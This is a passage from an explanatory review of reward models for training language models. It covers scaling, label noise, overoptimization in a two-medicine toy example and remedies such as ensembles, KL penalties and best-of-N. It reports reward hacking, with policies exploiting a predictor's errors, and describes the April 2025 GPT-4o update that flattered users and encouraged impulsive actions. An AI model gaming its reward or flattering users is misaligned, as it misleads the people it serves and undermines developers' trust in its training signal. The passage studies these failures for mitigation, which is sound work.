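| Reward model | Parameters | Correct response has the more elaborate style | Same style | Incorrect response has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
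| Skywork, on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

In the Qwen3 series, a 13-fold increase in size hardly changed the results when style pointed to the correct response, but added 15 points when style was misleading. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' suggestion that small models rely more on simple features. Yet INF-ORM, by far the largest model in the table, did little better than chance on the misleading pairs. Size seems to make these exceptions easier to learn, but the training data must also include them.

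In an experiment with an early version of the data, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving it as the data grew. They also reversed the labels on pairs that had failed the checks and added those pairs to the training set of the Llama-based model, which raised its average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels on those pairs must have contradicted the benchmarks' standard.

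Giving raters better tools and guidelines also helped. In a test on one round of data, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from people who also had search engines, language models and detailed guidelines for each task raised it to 74.2. In the Qwen3 series, a gain of that size requires roughly doubling the model's parameters.

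Reward models that reason in text before they score also become more accurate with size. Liu and colleagues list published results for J1, a reasoning model in two sizes. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 66.3% on human votes and from 59.2% to 72.9% on tests of correctness. *WorldPM* found a similar pattern. Reasoning alone does not make a small model accurate on human votes. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), five open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, several of which reason first, had accuracies of 57.1% to 63.8% on human votes.

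### Preferences that depend on the request

In most benchmarks, one response counts as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test in which the best response depends on what the user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts, each best answered by a different response. One task asks for a definition of armed robbery. One of its prompts calls for a precise legal definition, and another calls for a casual explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers.

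This design tests for an interaction between request and style. A predictor that ignored the prompt when scoring style would rank exactly half of the pairs correctly and pick the right response out of four a quarter of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 70.0% on the pairs and 49.3% on the choice among four. These models have learned part of the interaction, but they still pick the wrong response out of four about half the time.

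The Skywork model built on Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate on pairs, although the test included models with up to 685 billion. The largest models were general language models that Zhou and Li prompted to act as judges, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. But it shows that a very large model does not automatically apply what it has learned about styles and audiences when it scores responses. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked only a sample, so real users' preferences may be easier or harder to predict.

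### Does a more accurate predictor train a better policy?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several base models and data sets, and tested how well they picked the best of four responses. Larger reward models generally scored higher. Their best one built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 76.1, compared with 72.8 for the best one with 8 billion. The larger model scored 7 points higher on factual accuracy and 8 higher on mathematics, but 4 lower on detecting off-topic answers. In mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did better than those built on Llama with 70 billion, because the Qwen model was already better at mathematics.

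They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Some of the reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all averaged close to 60. Reward models built on a different line of models often produced worse policies, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest.

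This suggests that predictor accuracy did not limit these policies. But Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the comparison leaves out most of the harm from excessive optimization. Even the additive predictor improves patients' treatment when optimization is weak. A predictor that is large enough for this kind of training might still fail under stronger optimization.

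### A reward model that rejects its own training labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used open reward model with 435 million parameters from the OpenAssistant project. Its training data included Anthropic's collection of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of those comparisons, the model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected.

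An earlier version of the model, which had not trained on Anthropic's comparisons, ranked 57% of them correctly. Training raised this to 74%. The new version corrected 26% of the pairs but misranked 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Both versions misranked another 18%.

Either too little capacity or ambiguous comparisons could produce such errors. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label every response as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of the pairs, both responses got the same labels. Where the labels differed, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions had ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked wrongly. Two separately trained models thus tended to differ from human choices on the same pairs.

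These labels are uncertain. In an appendix, the 2024 preprint of *SEAL* repeats the labelling on 1% of the data with two smaller language models. Their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness and somewhat less for helpfulness, but hardly at all for some features of style.

Human disagreement gives a rough idea of how well any predictor could do. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the paid raters in only about 63% of comparisons. If each person independently picks the more popular response with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.755. A perfect predictor of the majority view would therefore disagree with about 24.5% of individual labels, nearly the same as the 26% in *SEAL*.

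If some pairs are harder than others, a perfect predictor would disagree with more of the labels, up to 37% in the extreme case where people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. This calculation is crude because it treats researchers and raters as one population, but it shows that a predictor could disagree with 26% of labels even if it had enough capacity.

Early stopping is another explanation. A network with 435 million parameters could probably memorize most of the 160,800 labels with enough training. Developers have usually trained reward models for a single pass through the data, because memorized labels do not help with new responses. Longer training could therefore reduce the 26% without improving the model's predictions on new responses. But a single pass can also be too few. Of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, one for each combination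 of base model and data, eight had made two passes.

Some of the errors probably come from the predictor. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added explicit features of the text to several reward models, including the one in *SEAL*, and accuracy on pairs rose by roughly 7% to 11%. If the errors came only from noise in the labels, these features would not have helped. All of the models improved, including the largest, at 7 billion parameters, so the smallest models were not the only ones missing information. Revel and colleagues leave open whether noisy comparisons or an inaccurate model caused the errors on very similar responses.

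### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

According to that explanation, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

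Nothing in the account suggests that the reward predictor was too small. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a larger predictor would match their ratings more accurately and so would still reward flattery. The main fault seems to be the feedback OpenAI chose and how heavily it weighted it. The way the signals were combined may also have contributed. In a weighted sum, enough user approval can make up for a low score on the main signal. A rule that counted approval only when the answer was also honest would need an interaction between the two, like the one missing from the additive predictor. OpenAI did not publish its formula, so this is conjecture.

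### What laboratories do not publish

OpenAI gave the size of InstructGPT's reward model, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted GPT-4's size and training details. The leading developers of closed models do not routinely publish their reward models' parameter counts, the number of comparisons used to train them, or how often they agree with new human judgements. They also do not usually say how they weight several reward signals, or how a reward model's accuracy changes as the policy trains against it. Even *WorldPM*, which is unusually open about model sizes, uses undisclosed internal preference data for its final policy training.

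Outsiders can study open reward models in detail, but they cannot tell how closely these resemble the ones used to train the most widely used assistants. When a deployed model misbehaves, they also lack the information to check whether a larger reward model would have prevented it.

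## What reduces the harm when the predictor is too small?

Developers need to know why a predictor is failing before they choose a remedy. More ratings cannot make up for a predictor that is too small, and if the ratings themselves are wrong, enlarging the predictor will not correct them.

### Detecting a predictor that cannot fit

One way to test whether a predictor is too small is to train predictors of several sizes on growing samples and plot their errors on new judgements. If capacity is the problem, the small predictor's error levels off while a larger one's keeps falling. The ten-medicine example shows this pattern only in large samples, and in small ones the additive predictor has the lower error. If all sizes level off at the same error, the more likely causes are noisy judgements or an input that every predictor lacks.

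Developers can also train a predictor for many passes over its training pairs and check whether it fits them. If it does but fails on new pairs, it lacks data. If it keeps misranking its training pairs, it may lack capacity, though noisy labels have the same effect on a small model. Developers can estimate how much of the misfit is noise by collecting several judgements of each pair. A large network can fit the training pairs by memorizing their labels, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will rank new responses correctly.

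*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that learns from people's demonstrations and pushes, and checks whether its model can explain them. In that model, the probability of a human input is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is a weighted sum of the features in the model. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and if β is very large, the person almost always chooses the lowest-cost action. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights. If some set of weights explains the input, the robot assigns most of the probability to those weights and a high β. If none does, the input looks random under all of them, and only low values of β remain plausible.

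The robot arm carried a cup, and its model had three features: movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people showed it how to avoid the laptop, and ten of their demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. They then showed it how to keep the cup away from their bodies. No feature described this, and confidence stayed low for all weights. But when the arm started from another position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly assigned high confidence to the laptop feature.

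In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it. The robot scaled each update by the probability that its features could explain the push. When the relevant feature was missing, the final movement was closer to the desired one than with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. Scaling the updates keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference, but does not teach it the missing one.

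Bobu and colleagues add that a low β can also mean that the robot has a wrong model of how people act. A more flexible reward can fit almost any single input, so a misfit shows up only across many varied inputs. In reward models for language, doubling all of a predictor's scores has the same effect on its predictions as doubling β, so small score differences may reflect a misfit, careless raters or responses that are about equally good.

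### Adding what the predictor lacks

A larger pretrained predictor is the most direct remedy, and it usually helped in the gold-reward experiments. But it is expensive, and it still needs examples of the cases the smaller one got wrong.

If only one feature is missing, people may be able to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) extends the robot's confidence check so that the robot asks for "feature traces" when its confidence falls below a threshold. To teach distance from the laptop, the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away. The robot assumes that the feature weakens along the path, so every pair of positions gives it a comparison. Traces averaged 39 positions, or 741 comparisons each. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry rule. The robot then adds the feature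 to its reward with a weight of zero and adjusts the weight using the person's original push.

In three tasks, the resulting reward was closer to the true one than a reward that a neural network learned from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. In a simulation, 12 people new to the method gave ten traces per feature. Rewards built on their features still beat the network's, even though the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. The network was larger and received the arm's raw position, so it probably had enough capacity. Traces seem to help mainly because each one isolates a single feature, whereas a demonstration mixes all the features with the trade-offs between them.

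The person has to know what is missing and be able to act it out, which is hard for something as abstract as comfort. In the study, the researchers told participants which feature to teach. The robot's state had only 27 numbers, yet the network still learned poorly when given both positions and orientations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the idea before the robot starts work. People teach each feature separately, then give demonstrations that show how to combine them.

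Reasoning before scoring gives a reward model more capacity without adding parameters. A model that scores directly passes the text once through a fixed number of layers. One that reasons first writes intermediate conclusions and uses them as further input, so it can do more computation on harder cases. If it has learned a rule about combining the two medicines, it could write that the patient takes both and then apply the rule, which a weighted sum of the two inputs cannot do.

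The evidence that agents benefit from reward models that reason is mixed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these models do consistently better on validation tests than reward models that only answer, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

### Collecting judgements on what the agent does now

A limited predictor fits best where most of its data are. If developers keep collecting judgements of the agent's current behaviour and refitting the predictor, its errors move to outcomes the agent no longer produces.

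Suppose the agent in the two-medicine example changes its policy only slightly between refits of the predictor, each time starting from its current policy. Because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the predictor's scores on the current data, each small step raises true utility or leaves it unchanged. True utility rises from 0.65 to 0.79 and stays there, with 5% of patients receiving both medicines. The additive predictor then gives every outcome the same score, so the agent has no reason to change further. The predictor's mean squared error on the current patients is 0.26, three times what it was on the original data. Even so, utility is far higher than the −0.85 the agent reached by strongly optimizing the original predictor.

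The agent does better still if the patients are not split evenly between the medicines. If slightly more of them receive A, the weight on B eventually turns negative while the weight on A stays positive, and the agent ends up giving A alone, which is the best possible choice. The final predictor scores "B alone" at −2, an error of 3 points, but this does no harm while A is available because the agent almost never gives B alone.

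Large steps can produce a cycle instead. In the next table, the agent starts each round from its original policy and trains with b = 8, the strongest optimization in the earlier example. Each new predictor learns from unlimited ratings, but only of the latest policy's patients.

| Round | Score for neither | Score for one medicine | Score for both | What the agent gives | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
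| 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.75 | Mostly both | −0.85 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Almost always neither | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Mostly both | −0.96 |

In round 2, the predictor correctly learns that giving one medicine is better than giving two, but an additive rule implies that giving none is better still. In round 3, it learns that one is better than none, which implies that two are best. Keeping the ratings from all earlier rounds ends the cycle after round 2, but the agent then keeps giving patients no medicine.

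Wolf and colleagues experimented with repeated data collection for language models and compared starting points for each new round of policy training. Restarting from the original policy was robust but limited how far the agent could improve. Agents trained from other starting points often failed to recover from overoptimization in early rounds.

New human judgements in every round are expensive, so some recent methods update the predictor without them. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt at every training step, and the reward model adjusts itself on those responses before scoring them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model an extra input, the policy's internal activations, which change during training even for the same response. The paper describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to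 give high scores to apologies, a fixed pattern of the kind a policy can exploit. Both methods adapt the predictor as the policy changes, but neither the activations nor the policy's own responses provide information about what people want. If the predictor and the original judgements both miss something, these methods have no obvious way to detect it.

### Limiting the optimization

Developers who cannot improve the reward can still limit how strongly the agent optimizes it by stopping training early, penalizing KL divergence or drawing fewer responses in best-of-N sampling. Marklund and colleagues proved that an intermediate strength of optimization can be useful, but their proof applies only to rewards for outcomes. It does not cover training an agent to imitate human actions, but an imitator cannot be expected to find solutions that people do not know.

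Limiting the agent's KL divergence from the starting policy reduces the harm but doesn't steer the agent toward a better policy. In the medicine example, a policy that gives every patient exactly one medicine has a KL divergence of 0.42 from the starting policy and a utility of 1. An agent that raises the additive score with the same KL divergence reaches a utility of about 0.71.

Experiments with language models show a similar drawback. Coste and colleagues trained policies against single predictors of 44 million parameters, with a quarter of the training labels reversed. A KL penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced the gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' setup, a KL penalty gave no better gold reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect limited benefit from a KL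 penalty, which does not correct the predictor's errors and discourages good changes along with bad ones.

Best-of-N with a small N limits the harm from the predictor's errors. The sampler can choose an outcome only if it appears among the N draws, so no outcome can become more than N times as common as before, however large those errors are. With four draws, the share of patients given both medicines rises from 1% to at most 4%, and average utility is 0.91. A policy trained with a KL penalty to the same KL divergence, 0.36, gives both medicines to about 10% of patients and has an average utility of about 0.74. Its average predicted score is slightly higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.94 for best-of-four.

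*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. In its tests on summaries and safety, best-of-N came close to this limit, while direct preference optimization and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. But each method was scored on the same reward it optimized. With a flawed predictor, a method that raises the score more efficiently may also exploit the predictor's errors more efficiently. Best-of-N also takes a lot of computation, needing almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the high end of the KL range.

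The same paper proposes a way to choose a penalty before training. Developers draw responses from the starting policy, obtain a trusted rating for each one, and weight the ratings by e^(score/τ), where the score comes from the predictor. The weighted average estimates the true utility of a policy trained perfectly with penalty τ. For the two medicines, this would show that utility peaks near b = 1.6 (τ of about 0.6). In the experiments, which used a reward model's scores as the ratings, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, though people could rarely rate that many. Weak penalties need more responses because a few high-scoring ones then dominate the average. The method also cannot detect harmful responses missing from the sample.

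Early stopping also requires a trusted measure of quality, because the predicted score does not show when true utility has peaked.

### Combining several predictors

An ensemble is a group of predictors that score the same response. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two penalize responses on which the predictors disagree.

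Disagreement among predictors can be a sign of missing data. Suppose five complete predictors for the two medicines are trained on data that includes no patient who took both. Their interaction weights then stay at their random starting values, say −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. All five score a single medicine at 1, but their scores for both medicines together are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 2, so an agent that maximizes the mean gives both medicines. An agent that maximizes the lowest score, or the mean minus the variance, gives a single medicine, because each of these measures is 0 for both medicines and 1 for one.

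Training five additive predictors on the first data set produces no such warning. Least squares has one solution, so all five score "both" at 1.75 and the variance is zero. Even if they learned from different samples, averaging them could not supply the missing term, because the average of several functions of the form k + v·a + w·b has the same form, with each parameter averaged.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of independently trained predictors grows, the policy trained on their average score approaches the one that their expected score would produce. The gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of predictors. The agent does as well as with the true reward if the predictors are right on average, but adding predictors doesn't remove an error they all share.

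Unlike the mean, the lower of two additive functions need not be additive. For the predictors from rounds 1 and 2 of the cycle above, the lower score is 0.08 for neither medicine, 0.92 for one and −1.0 for both, so an agent that maximizes it gives a single medicine. The combination has more capacity than either predictor alone. This works because the two predictors learned from different patients and because the interaction between the medicines is harmful. If the medicines strengthened each other, taking the lowest score could make the agent miss the best treatment.

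Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five predictors that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-N, the ensembles outperformed the average single predictor by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were reversed. Averaging the predictors' scores still led to overoptimization with reversed labels, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization with a KL penalty of only 0.01, without notably reducing gold reward. Four or five predictors were enough, and the gains were in addition to those from larger predictors and more data.

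The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that ensembles mainly reduce estimation error. Results on human judgements were less favourable. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward predictor. Predictors of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out judgements. But when two predictors from different pretraining runs each chose one of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

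In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter predictors chose the best of N summaries, and a larger reward model compared those choices with the starting policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single predictor, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. The five-run ensemble is more diverse but takes much more compute, because developers have to repeat the pretraining.

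Disagreement within an ensemble of reward predictors doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble from different pretraining runs, about 50% of its answers ended up in list form, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. A summarizer trained for quality doubled the length of its summaries, while one trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The members all rewarded these changes. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases but too little about cases far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same way.

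These shared errors could occur even if the predictors were large enough. The predictors could probably have represented a limit on lists or length, but the data contained few responses extreme enough for them to learn it. Predictors can therefore agree because they all lack the same data, because they are all too small, or because their score is correct.

### Coarser scores

Reward models often give different scores to equally good responses. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One widely used reward model scored six correct names from −1.3 to −19.3 and one wrong name −18.8, higher than the lowest-scoring correct name. A policy can learn to favor responses with higher scores even when the differences have nothing to do with quality.

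One remedy is to turn the reward model's scores into a few levels. For each response, the software runs the reward model four times, each time with a different random 2% of its internal units switched off, and uses the spread of the results to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount and replaces each score with the rank of its group.

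Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of four reward models at two KL penalties and tested it on three benchmarks. The grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and worse by that much in none. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 39.5% to 45.9% with one reward model. It fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with another, but one run failed and the results varied too much between runs for this to count as a significant loss. Training took about 15% longer. Averaging the four scores did not improve accuracy on a benchmark of equally good answers, so the benefit seems to come from the grouping.

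The supporting theory assumes that the predictor's errors are small compared with real differences in quality, an assumption that a predictor that is too small can violate. The additive predictor gives equally spaced scores to no treatment, one medicine and both medicines, with both medicines scoring highest. A tolerance wide enough to group both medicines with a single medicine also groups a single medicine with no treatment. With a narrower tolerance, both medicines still rank first.
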